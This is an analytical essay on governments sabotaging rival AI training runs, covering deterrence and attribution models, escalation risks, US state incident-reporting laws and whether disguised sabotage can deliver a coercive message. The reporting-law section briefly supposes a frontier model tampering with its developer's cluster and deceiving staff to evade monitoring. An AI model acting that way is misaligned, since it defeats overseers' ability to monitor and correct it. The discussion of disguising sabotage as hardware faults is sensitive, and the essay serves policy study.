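A government that considers retaliating also has to think about how its policy will affect future attacks. Baliga and colleagues study this with a game between one defender and several possible attackers:

1. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack. It knows how much it would gain and decides whether to go ahead.
2. The defender receives a signal. The signal may suggest that nothing has happened, or it may point to a particular attacker with more or less certainty.
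3. The defender decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

The signal can mislead the defender in three ways. It can indicate an attack when there was none (a false alarm), fail to reveal a real attack (a detection failure), or point to the wrong attacker (a misidentification). When the target is a training run, ordinary breakdowns cause many false alarms.

The defender gains by punishing a guilty party but loses by punishing an innocent one, so it retaliates only when it is sure enough of the suspect's guilt.

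If the cost of suffering retaliation is set at 1, an attacker goes ahead when

gain from attacking > chance of retaliation if it attacks − chance of retaliation if it does not

A country may face retaliation for an accident or for somebody else's attack. If it expects to be blamed whenever a rival's cluster breaks down, it has less to gain from refraining from sabotage.

The main result is that when one country becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects the others less, which encourages them to attack. Suppose the evidence fits countries A and B equally well, and both attack equally often. The defender considers each 50 percent likely to be guilty. If A starts attacking three times as often, the same evidence makes A 75 percent likely to be guilty and B 25 percent. B now has less reason to fear retaliation, so it attacks more often.

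A country can't plan deterrence separately for each rival. If the United States focused on China whenever an American training run failed, other governments would have more opportunity to interfere and a reason to make their attacks look like China's. Baliga and colleagues find that attackers are more likely to imitate a country that is aggressive and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because the defender will readily believe evidence against it. In 2019, American officials reported that Russian hackers had used Iranian tools to break into organizations in the Middle East.

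### When better detection weakens deterrence

In this model, it always helps to catch more attacks whose author is clear or to reduce false alarms. Fewer false alarms make each remaining alarm stronger evidence of an attack. If detecting an attack and identifying its author are independent, the defender's beliefs depend on the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate. Halving the false-alarm rate raises that ratio as much as doubling the detection rate. An operator that learns which ordinary repairs leave gaps in the logs therefore helps deter attacks, even if it never catches a saboteur.

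Other improvements can backfire. In one of the paper's invented examples, Iran may be attacked by Israel or Saudi Arabia, and it retaliates only when it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of all attacks, but evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia is always correct. Then Iran learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones appear to come from Saudi Arabia.

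Evidence against Saudi Arabia is now too weak for Iran to act on, so Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity, up from 50 percent of them. Some of its attacks look like Israel's, which weakens the evidence against Israel too. Iran ends up never retaliating, and Israel also attacks at every opportunity, up from 80 percent. A company could create a similar problem by installing a monitor that detects many more cases of tampering but tends to identify the wrong culprit.

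Better evidence about a single attacker can also lead to more attacks. In another example, the United States sees suspicious activity after 75 percent of North Korean attacks and on 25 percent of occasions without an attack. It then discovers code that only North Korea uses, which it finds in a quarter of the attacks. Finding the code proves North Korea's guilt, but not finding it makes suspicious activity look more like a false alarm. The United States becomes less willing to retaliate when it doesn't find the code, and North Korea's attacks rise from 25 to 33 percent of its opportunities.

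In both examples, the attackers know how good the defender's detection is. A defender that secretly improved its detection would avoid the problem, though it would give up any deterrent effect from announcing the improvement. The model also assumes that the defender benefits from retaliating against the right culprit, which may not be true of a company or a weak state. A victim that mainly wants to repair its cluster has good reason to want better detection even if it doesn't deter anyone.

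A defender can avoid some of these problems by committing to a policy in advance. In a third example, the defender sometimes sees strong evidence of an attack and sometimes sees an ambiguous sign that is equally likely whether or not there was an attack. If it decides case by case, it retaliates half the time after either signal. The best advance policy is to ignore the ambiguous sign and retaliate three-quarters of the time after strong evidence. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), a shorter article for policymakers by the same researchers, recommends aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and forbearance when it isn't. Under that advice, most sabotage that resembles an equipment fault would call for forbearance.

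### When it makes sense to blame someone

A victim may keep quiet even when it knows who attacked. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models this choice with one attacker and one victim. The attacker is vulnerable to blame if the victim can hurt it by naming it or striking back. The victim may not know whether the attacker is vulnerable.

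A victim that doesn't know should blame the attacker when

v > (C − n) / (g + C)

Here v is the probability that the attacker is vulnerable, and g is what the victim gains by blaming a vulnerable attacker. C is the harm to the victim from blaming an attacker that isn't vulnerable, such as looking weak when nothing follows, and n is the harm from saying nothing, such as public anger.

Suppose g is 4 and C is 6. If n is 1, blaming the attacker is worthwhile when the attacker is more than 50 percent likely to be vulnerable. If public anger raises n to 4, the threshold falls to 20 percent. Edwards and colleagues think such growing pressure helped lead the United States to publicly blame Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee in 2016, although President Barack Obama doubted that public shaming would work.

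Sabotage that looks like a hardware fault puts much less pressure on the victim to blame someone. Few people expect a government to blame anyone for a broken GPU, so n may be close to zero, and the threshold in the example rises to 60 percent. The model also assumes that the victim knows it was attacked. If there is only a 50 percent chance of an attack, and blaming somebody for an accident also carries a penalty of 6, then blame has at most a 50 percent chance of succeeding. That is below the threshold, so the victim should stay silent even if it is certain that the suspect is vulnerable.

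Silence can be rational after an obvious attack too. Edwards and colleagues use the model to explain why Syria didn't immediately acknowledge Israel's 2007 strike on its nuclear facility. Syria probably knew who was responsible but had no good way to respond, and complaining without responding would have made it look weak.

In this model, a victim rarely deters attacks by getting better at attribution, because an attacker that isn't vulnerable to blame will attack regardless of what the victim knows. The victim does better by reducing what an attacker can gain or by increasing what the attacker loses when blamed. For an AI company, faster recovery and well-protected checkpoints reduce the gain, and are worth having even if the company never learns whether a failure was deliberate.

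### Can ambiguity prevent a crisis?

If a government can plausibly call an attack an accident, it can avoid a confrontation it doesn't want. The political scientist Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that rival governments sometimes help keep each other's covert operations secret. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft. American leaders knew but kept quiet because the news would have increased pressure at home to widen the war.

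A suspicious breakdown in a training cluster could give a government even more room to stay silent, because it may not have to hide an enemy's role and can let the company's first explanation stand. Silence is most likely to work when few people know about the evidence, the damage is limited and the attack seems to be over. It is harder to maintain if engineers leak the evidence or the attacker strikes again. Repeated silence may also persuade the attacker that sabotage is safe, the problem Baliga and colleagues study.

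Ambiguity can also make an accident look like an attack. In *Cyber Warfare and Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), James Acton, who studies nuclear policy, describes three ways this kind of mistake could happen. A state could mistake spying for attack preparations. Malicious software could spread by accident from its intended target to a more sensitive system. Or a third party's operation could look like the work of the state's main opponent.

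Acton writes about nuclear forces, but all three could happen in a training cluster. Suppose a cooling pump fails during a military standoff, and investigators then find a rival's spyware on the cluster's network. The spyware may have had nothing to do with the pump, but officials would find it hard to believe this was a coincidence.

A crisis also changes how officials read the same evidence. If they expect an attack, a gap in the logs that they would normally attribute to a hurried repair can look like sabotage. They may be right to be more suspicious, since a rival has more reason to attack during a crisis. But parts continue to fail at the usual rate, so there will still be many accidents that officials could mistake for attacks.

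The 1998 episode known as Solar Sunrise was close to Acton's third case. While the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq, the Department of Defense discovered intrusions into its networks that seemed to come from Abu Dhabi. According to Baliga and colleagues, investigators first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

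A false accusation can also start a chain of retaliation. Edwards and colleagues point out that an innocent country blamed for an accident may treat the accusation or the punishment as an attack and respond. Baliga and colleagues suggest that confusion might sometimes break such a chain, because an innocent country that can't tell who struck it may not strike anyone. They don't model this possibility, and it would offer little protection if the retaliating country acted openly.

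The evidence for both views is limited. In Carson's historical cases, governments held back, but in most of them leaders already wanted to keep the conflict small. Acton's argument is mostly hypothetical, since no nuclear war has started this way. Ambiguity seems more likely to calm a conflict when relations are stable and the victim has time to investigate. It is more dangerous when the two sides are already close to fighting, several systems fail at once, or leaders think that losing a few weeks of training could decide a race. Hendrycks and colleagues' theory of mutual sabotage applies mainly to the last situation, when a state seems close to superintelligence. Accidents may therefore be hardest to dismiss in the most important training runs.

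### What rivals could agree on in advance

Governments could reduce the danger by deciding in peacetime how they will handle a suspicious failure. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in the 1971 Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, promising to notify each other immediately of any signs of interference with their missile warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war. An agreement on AI could set up a channel for similar notices about major failures at training sites, with named officials who know enough about clusters to discuss the evidence.

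A government that receives a question through such a channel will deny responsibility whether or not it is guilty, so a denial alone is weak evidence of innocence. Its answer may be more useful if it includes information the other side can check, such as a warning that the same network switches have been failing in its own clusters. Baliga and colleagues also suggest that a defender can sometimes learn something by asking one suspect about the others.

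Rivals could also share their ordinary failure rates. If both sides knew how often a new type of GPU failed, a bad month would surprise them less. Companies would worry that others could use the figures to work out the size of their clusters, or how many extra failures a saboteur could cause unnoticed. They could reduce these risks by giving the data to a trusted third party, which would publish only combined rates after a delay. But a single cluster's failure rate can vary so much from month to month that a shared average wouldn't explain every bad month. It would probably be more useful for finding defects that affect many companies' hardware at the same time.

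For the most serious cases, the two sides could agree to admit outside investigators. They would have to settle in advance which logs and parts the investigators could examine and what they could publish. The investigators might report only whether the evidence fitted a known fault, without describing the model or the company's training methods.

Outside experts may not convince the accused state. When South Korea investigated the 2010 sinking of its warship Cheonan, it included experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden. The investigators concluded that a North Korean torpedo had sunk the ship, but North Korea rejected the finding. Investigators chosen by both sides before any incident would be harder to dismiss as partisan. A state could still refuse to cooperate, as China did with Finland's investigation of the Newnew Polar Bear. Refusal would be only weak evidence of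 guilt, because an innocent state may also want to protect its secrets.

Edwards and colleagues find that conflict becomes more likely when one side is much better at attribution, because the weaker side expects to be attacked and has little to lose by attacking first. A state with better tools might therefore benefit from helping its rival investigate accidents, but it would have to avoid revealing how it identifies the rival's own operations.

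### Would a company have to report suspected sabotage?

California and New York have laws requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, but in most cases neither law would cover suspected sabotage of a training run. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The two laws define a "critical safety incident" in nearly identical words. The definitions appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California law, and in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026). They cover four kinds of incident:

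- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights (its parameters) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests meant to provoke this behavior don't count.

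A saboteur who corrupts a model's parameters changes its weights without permission, but the incident is reportable under the first category only if someone is hurt. Destroying a large cluster might cause more than $1 billion in property damage, which meets the damage threshold for a catastrophic risk, but the damage must also come from a frontier model doing one of several things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Damage by a foreign government's drones or human hackers wouldn't qualify. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage either.

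Read literally, both laws could exclude an incident early in a training run, even if it otherwise fitted one of the four categories. They define a frontier model as one that was trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a run in which it intends to use that much computation, but the model itself may not qualify until the run passes the threshold.

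The laws are more likely to apply if an AI system is the saboteur. If a frontier model tampered with its developer's cluster and deceived the staff to avoid their monitoring, the fourth category might cover the incident even if nobody was hurt.

The states also differ in how they treat uncertainty. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident. New York gives 72 hours, and the clock can start before the company is sure, because the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires only that the developer learn facts that establish a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes this as a significant change that lawmakers won from the governor, who had proposed California's approach. It would matter for a company that strongly suspects an attack but can't prove one. However,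 a reasonable belief in sabotage is not enough, because the company would need to reasonably believe that the incident fits one of the four categories.

New York's original bill came closer to covering sabotage. It included unauthorized access to a model's weights and, according to the text published by Counsel Stack, the critical failure of technical controls. The bill required "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, but not an injury. It still would probably not have covered someone who only damaged a cooling system. Legislators repealed and replaced that version in 2026.

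California requires large developers to plan for one form of sabotage, unauthorized changes to unreleased weights. They must publish a framework that includes how they protect the weights from such changes by insiders or outsiders. They usually don't have to report an attack that gets past these protections, unless another law applies.

Both states already have some of what a reporting system for suspected sabotage would need. They exempt incident reports from public-records laws and let developers amend a report when they learn more. In California, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services runs a portal where developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents confidentially. Legislators could add a category for serious training failures whose cause is still unknown, so a company could ask for help without calling the failure an attack.

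## Can an attacker use sabotage to send a message?

A government might sabotage a rival's training run to slow it down. It might also want the rival to change course, for example by dropping a project or accepting inspections. Sabotage can slow a run even if the victim thinks a part broke, but it can't persuade the victim to change course unless the victim suspects sabotage.

### Four steps from damage to demand

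A message gets through only if the victim notices the disruption, judges it deliberate, identifies the attacker and understands what the attacker wants. Disguise makes each of these steps less likely. The victim may not notice a small slowdown, and will probably respond to a convincing imitation of a hardware fault by making a repair. False clues point to somebody else, and an attacker who denies the act can't easily attach a demand to it.

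Suppose the victim has an 80 percent chance of noticing the disruption. If it notices, it has a 50 percent chance of judging the disruption deliberate. If it does, it has a 60 percent chance of correctly identifying the attacker, and then a 50 percent chance of understanding the demand. The probability that the victim understands the message is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 12 percent.

| What the victim concludes | Probability |
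|---|---|
| Nothing is wrong | 20% |
| It was an ordinary failure | 40% |
| It was sabotage, but by the wrong party or by someone unknown | 16% |
| It was sabotage by the right party, but the demand is unclear | 12% |
| The intended message | 12% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how several moderate doubts combine to make success unlikely. Making any one step certain would raise the overall probability to at most 24 percent. The victim is also more likely to recognize sabotage without identifying the attacker than to receive the message, so it could blame an innocent country.

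Open attacks avoid most of these problems. Nobody could mistake the drone strikes on Yandex's data centers for equipment faults for long, and Ukraine soon explained why it had carried them out.

### Delay or a message

If the victim blames the hardware, that helps an attacker who wants to cause delay but hurts one who wants to deter or coerce. Let q be the chance that the victim recognizes any one attack as deliberate. If each attack delays the victim by a day, and the victim shuts the attacker out as soon as it recognizes one, the attacker can expect to carry out 1/q attacks and cause 1/q days of delay.

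In the example, q is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the attacker gets 2.5 attacks on average, and each has a 12 percent chance of delivering the message. With a better disguise that cuts q to 0.04, the attacker gets 25 attacks and causes 25 days of delay, but each has only a 1.2 percent chance of delivering the message.

If the attacker keeps going until the victim recognizes the sabotage, disguise only delays the message. But at one attack a week, the better-disguised campaign would last about half a year on average. By then, the training run that the attacker objected to might be finished.

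### Hidden first, then revealed

An attacker might sabotage a run in secret and later reveal the sabotage along with a demand. The earlier damage would then prove what the attacker can do.

Governments have revealed their own secret cyber operations before. *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* (Poznansky and Perkoski, 2016) notes that current and former American officials anonymously acknowledged responsibility for Stuxnet. Unnamed officials later disclosed an American operation that put Russian power plants at risk, which War on the Rocks describes as part of a campaign to warn Moscow against interfering in the 2018 midterm elections. Defense One's *Why US Officials Are Revealing More about Cyber Ops* (2020) argues that such publicity commits a government to act, because it loses credibility if it doesn't.

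These cases show that a government can reveal a hidden operation, but not that doing so changes the target's behavior. Stuxnet had already been discovered when the officials talked, so they weren't giving up a working weapon. A saboteur who reveals an operation that is still running usually loses it, because the details that prove the claim also help the victim's engineers remove the malware.

The secret phase also makes it harder to promise that the sabotage will stop. In *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?*, Lonergan and Poznansky (2023) explain that a coercing state must make its demand clear and credibly threaten harm that outweighs the benefits of defiance. It must also reassure the target that giving in will bring relief, which they consider perhaps the hardest part.

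An attacker will find it especially hard to reassure the victim that the sabotage has stopped if it looked like ordinary failure. If the victim gave in, its cluster would keep crashing from ordinary faults, and after months of hidden sabotage the victim would have good reason to think the attacker had broken its promise to stop. The attacker could identify everything it had altered so that engineers could check, but it would then be unable to resume the sabotage if the victim broke its side of the bargain.

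### Evidence that secret acts can communicate

Secret acts do sometimes carry messages. Carson and Yarhi-Milo (2017), in *Covert Communication*, argue that covert action can be intelligible, meaning that its audience understands the basic message, and credible, meaning that the audience believes it. Local allies and rival governments tend to observe an operation even when the public doesn't. They can then judge how determined the government behind it is from the costs and risks it accepts:

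- **Sunk costs:** the government has spent money and weapons that it can't recover.
- **Escalation risk:** the rival may respond by stepping up its own involvement.
- **Domestic risk:** the leader may face political trouble at home.

A government that cared little about the outcome would be less willing to accept these. Carson and Yarhi-Milo tested the argument on Soviet and American interventions in Angola and Afghanistan, using recently declassified records. They found that both rivals and local partners noticed covert military aid programs and drew conclusions from them about the sponsor's resolve.

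In a mostly favorable review, *Article Review 76*, O'Rourke (2017) points out that covert action usually involves fewer costs and risks than open action, so a rival might take it as a sign of weakness. Carson and Yarhi-Milo answer that when a leader can't realistically act openly, observers compare covert action with diplomacy or doing nothing, and it looks strong next to those.

O'Rourke thinks this answer fits some cases better than others. She counted 66 covert and 6 overt American attempts at regime change during the Cold War. In Eastern Europe, fear of a world war ruled out open intervention. In Guatemala and Chile, American leaders could have intervened openly but didn't think the stakes justified sending troops. She also asks how an audience can tell that a covert operation is meant as a signal, since governments have many other reasons for secrecy.

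It is harder to tell whether anyone acted at all when a training run breaks than in a covert war. Foreign weapons on a battlefield were clearly sent by someone, so observers can go straight to asking who sent them and why. A GPU, however, can fail without sabotage. The Cold War evidence is therefore useful for understanding how observers identify who acted and infer why, but it is of little use for predicting whether a victim will recognize disguised sabotage.

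A secret act can also frighten people who never learn exactly who was responsible. Hanni's *Intelligence and strategic communication* describes how the Israeli intelligence service Mossad poisoned Wadi Haddad, a Palestinian militant leader, who died slowly in an East Berlin hospital in 1978. Mossad's counterterrorism chief said that stories of such suffering spread to other militants, frightened them and led them to make mistakes, though he had an interest in thinking so. Rumors of sabotage might similarly unsettle engineers at other AI companies, even if the engineers did not learn what the saboteur wanted them to stop doing.

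### Why cyber operations coerce poorly

Research on coercion by computer is more skeptical. *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2017) is an early example. Erica Lonergan, who wrote it under the name Borghard, returned to the subject in the 2023 article with Poznansky. They point out that victims struggle to attribute cyber operations, attackers can't announce them without losing access, and most do modest damage that victims can reverse.

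Choosing a cyberattack can undermine the threat. If the target thinks a government chose it to avoid the risks and sacrifices of stronger action, the target will doubt that stronger action is coming. O'Rourke raises the same problem for covert action in general.

Lonergan and Poznansky don't think cyber operations are uniquely bad at coercion. Sanctions and bombing also often fail, and leaders use them anyway when they have no better options. The same may be true of sabotaging AI projects, so evidence that coercion rarely works doesn't show that governments won't try it. According to Columbia SIPA's *Professor Erica Lonergan Awarded the 2025 Amos Perlmutter Prize* (2026), Lonergan's later research found that many American practitioners remained optimistic about cyber coercion despite little evidence of success.

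Carson and Yarhi-Milo are partly answering a different question from the skeptics. A rival may correctly conclude from a secret operation that its enemy is determined and still refuse to do what the enemy wants.

### Making a disguised attack understood

Attackers who want the victim to understand their message have to give up some concealment. Poznansky and Perkoski expect attackers to claim responsibility mainly when they need the victim to comply. A spy doesn't need the victim's cooperation and could lose access by claiming responsibility. Poznansky and Perkoski also expect activists to claim attacks more often than states do, because activists need to prove their abilities and are harder to punish.

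#### Private claims

A private claim of responsibility can identify the attacker and state the demand in one message. It also lets the victim give in without public embarrassment. The attacker can still deny the act in public, and *Denying the Obvious* reports that such denials have a significant calming effect, although an earlier study by Pischedda and Cheon had found none. But the victim can publish the private claim as a confession. Successful private coercion is also very difficult to study, because outsiders can't tell whether a silent victim is ignorant or pretending to be.

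A blackmailer may not need to give a name. Poznansky and Perkoski cite the hack of Sony Pictures, in which a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace demanded that the company not release a film. North Korea denied involvement, but the threat partly worked because Sony knew that the hackers had its files. Someone who had stolen an AI company's model could also make an anonymous threat. A saboteur has no such ready proof, because a crash doesn't show that anyone caused it.

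#### Advance warning

A state can also warn a rival without breaking anything. *Swaggering in Cyberspace* (Neuman and Poznansky, 2016) proposes that the state privately reveal a flaw in the rival's systems, together with a demand. For an AI company, the flaw might be a way into its checkpoint storage that the company didn't know about.

A state can send a message without sabotage by telling a rival about a flaw it found in the rival's systems. The rival can then fix the flaw, but will wonder what else the state has found. Giving up the chance to use a valuable flaw shows resolve, and the choice of flaw indicates how much the state cares. Since nothing has failed, the rival doesn't have to distinguish sabotage from a fault.

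The warning has its own drawbacks. When the rival fixes the flaw, the attacker may also lose other ways in that depend on it, and the rival may misunderstand the warning. Neuman and Poznansky also doubt that cyber threats can win large concessions. They write that the United States would not give up Hawaii to avoid a blackout. Similarly, a country that believes superintelligence will decide its future probably won't stop trying to build it because of one flaw in its storage system.

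#### Target and timing

An attacker could hint at its purpose by disrupting only one project, or by striking just after the company announces it, but the same pattern helps investigators identify the attacker. Timing alone is a poor hint on a large cluster. At Llama 3's average rate of unexpected interruptions, a run has about a 62 percent chance of at least one in the three hours after any announcement, even without an attack.

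#### Repetition

An attacker can send a clearer message by repeating a pattern. If a cluster failed whenever a company started a certain kind of experiment and recovered whenever it stopped, the engineers might infer the demand. Lonergan (2022) describes a broader version of this idea from the strategist Michael Fischerkeller, who thinks rivals in constant contact online will gradually develop a shared sense of acceptable behavior.

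But misunderstandings also accumulate. If six attacks had independent outcomes with the probabilities in the example, the victim would have a 54 percent chance of understanding at least one, and a 65 percent chance of at least once recognizing sabotage but failing to name the right author. Real attacks aren't independent, since a victim who identifies one will reexamine the others, but repetition clearly raises both the chance of being understood and the risk that the victim blames an innocent party.

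#### Limited damage

An attacker could show both ability and restraint by stopping a run for an hour while leaving its checkpoints intact. But an ordinary interruption looks the same, so an attacker who does small, reversible damage must also explicitly claim responsibility for it. Even then, the victim may decide that it can tolerate the damage.

### Claims under a cover name

The hacking group Predatory Sparrow openly claims responsibility for its attacks on Iran, but its name may be a cover. It presents itself as an independent group of activists. Many analysts and news reports link it to Israel, which has not acknowledged a role.

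In June 2022, Predatory Sparrow claimed responsibility for attacks on three Iranian steel companies. It published a video that appeared to show workers leaving part of a plant before machinery there spilled molten steel and started a fire. The group said it had taken care to protect innocent people.

In December 2023, the group claimed an attack that disabled gas stations across Iran. A spokesman for the stations at first described a software problem. The oil minister said about 70 percent of stations were out of service and mentioned outside interference as a possible cause. The group called the attack a response to aggression by Iran and its proxies. It also said it had warned emergency services beforehand and deliberately left some stations working.

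The claim removed most of the doubt about whether the failure was deliberate but left it unclear which government, if any, was behind it. Attackers can also build a reputation under a cover name. After several attacks, Iran had reason to take the group's next threat seriously, even without knowing who its members were.

Predatory Sparrow was less clear about what Iran should do. Its demand to end "aggression" didn't specify which actions would end the attacks, and there is no public evidence that Iran changed its policy because of them. Iran also couldn't rely on the group to stay restrained. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, the group claimed an attack on the Iranian cryptocurrency exchange Nobitex that made about $90 million inaccessible to everyone.

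### Taking credit for an accident

Someone could also claim responsibility for an accidental failure. After a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada in August 2003, a group calling itself the Abu Hafs al-Masri Brigades said it was responsible. A joint American and Canadian investigation found no evidence of sabotage and identified ordinary causes, including overgrown trees and failed alarm software.

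A group may be tempted to claim that it caused an accidental failure. Poznansky and Perkoski note that several terrorist groups often claim the same attack, because each wants the reputation that comes with it. A large training cluster has several accidents a day that a group could claim. A false claim could also make the operator halt its run to look for an intruder who isn't there. States risk more by making false claims, since they could face retaliation for something they didn't do and would look foolish if engineers found the real cause.

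An operator can test a claim of responsibility by asking for details that only the saboteur should know, such as the contents of an altered file. The test isn't conclusive, because a spy or an employee might know the details of an accident.

A correct prediction is better evidence, but only if it is specific. At Llama 3's average rate, someone who predicted an interruption within a particular six-hour period would be right by luck about 86 percent of the time. Someone who picked one of the run's 2,048 servers at random and predicted it would interrupt training on a particular day would be right less than 0.4 percent of the time. Inside knowledge of which servers were unreliable would improve those odds.

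Naming the server in advance would let the operator remove it. To avoid this, the claimant could write the prediction, add some random text and send only a hash of the result. After the failure, the claimant would send the full text, and the operator could check that it matched the hash. This would be strong evidence that the claimant knew about the failure beforehand, but it would not reveal who the claimant was.

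### Would threats under MAIM be understood?

Mutual assured AI malfunction depends on rivals understanding each other's threats. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize that this understanding is harder to achieve than the technical work. They describe preparing cyberattacks on data centers as a "tame" problem with a clear measure of success, but defining thresholds and signaling intent as "wicked" problems with no clean solution.

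Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that states can solve the problems with using sabotage to send a message. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI progress is gradual, so a rival may never find an obvious point at which to act. The United States might take a Chinese threat of sabotage for a bluff, especially since the two countries trust each other so little. Most governments also still regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data center as outrageous.

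Even a well-understood threat might not be believable. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A country that threatened to sabotage an American project would have to convince the US government that it was willing to risk nuclear retaliation.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied to these and other critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They argue that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because its purpose is to disable a dangerous project before completion, not to punish an earlier attack. They also think deterrence can work without precise red lines. For example, American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test how destructive it would have to be.

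The argument about attribution is partly right. Suppose a project costs 30 and is worth 100 if it succeeds. With a 50 percent chance of success, its expected gain is 20. If the developer expects sabotage to cut that chance to 20 percent, its expected loss is 10, no matter who the saboteur is.

But the developer has to know that sabotage caused its losses. If it blames unreliable chips, it will buy more spares or change suppliers. The developer also has to believe that its own choices affect whether it is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja want threats to steer states away from especially risky methods, above all fully automated AI research. A developer that expects sabotage whichever method it uses has no reason to choose a safer one. A developer that wants to negotiate also needs to know who the attacker is, so that it knows whose conditions to meet.

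Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to make their limits clear mainly through continuing talks. If all other communication fails, they say, early escalations "themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed." But the early steps on the escalation ladder are espionage and covert sabotage, which victims are least likely to notice or understand.

If the target doesn't recognize sabotage as a warning, the attacker may also misread the lack of response. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a rival which hardens its project and disregards intermediate escalations would give other states "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions." But a company may add security for ordinary reasons, and its government may not respond because it mistook the warning for a hardware fault. The attacker might then move on to a more destructive attack, believing that its rival had defied it.

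Disguised sabotage can also weaken an open threat. If a government threatens to disrupt a rival's project and then sabotages it covertly, the rival may mistake the damage for ordinary breakdowns and conclude that the government was bluffing.

States could avoid much of this problem by announcing their conditions through diplomatic channels and using only attacks that the rival will recognize as warnings, though these attacks would be harder to deny and more likely to provoke a response. Sabotage that passes for ordinary failure could still delay a rival, but a state that used it should not assume that it had also delivered a warning.

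### A message that perhaps nobody sent

People can also find a message in sabotage that was not meant to communicate anything. After SentinelOne published its analysis of fast16 in April 2026, the Chinese security company Antiy interpreted the publication as an American threat. Antiy's *A "Psychological Warfare" to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* praises SentinelOne's technical work but calls the release a "strategic signal" to countries hostile to the United States, especially Iran.

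Antiy's argument relies heavily on timing. SentinelOne published its analysis when talks in the Middle East were close to collapse and a new American and Israeli war against Iran seemed possible. Antiy says that SentinelOne, by describing a program older and harder to detect than Stuxnet, suggested that the United States had more hidden weapons than its enemies could imagine. Antiy compares this to a military parade. It also points to SentinelOne's membership in a US government cybersecurity partnership and says that the share of SentinelOne's orders that came from official US bodies rose from 12 percent in 2021 to 37 percent in 2025.

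This is weak evidence that the government planned the release. SentinelOne began working on the program years before the crisis and presented its findings at a regular industry conference. Its government contracts give it a reason to please American officials, but Antiy offers no evidence that any official asked for the analysis or chose its date. Antiy also has its own reason to be suspicious of SentinelOne, because another researcher there had publicly criticized Antiy's term for the most capable attackers as a label reserved for the United States.

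SentinelOne also did not officially name the United States as the program's author, which Antiy attributes to commercial caution. The omission doesn't prove Antiy wrong, because a hint might be enough for an audience that already suspects the United States. But careful researchers would also avoid naming a country if they lacked proof.

The makers of fast16 went to great lengths to keep it hidden. Whatever SentinelOne intended by disclosing it, Antiy still inferred an author and a warning from the disclosure, but no specific demand.

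The same could happen if a security company discovered old sabotage in a training cluster and published its findings during a crisis. A rival government might take the report as a new threat, even if the people who ordered the sabotage had left office years before.
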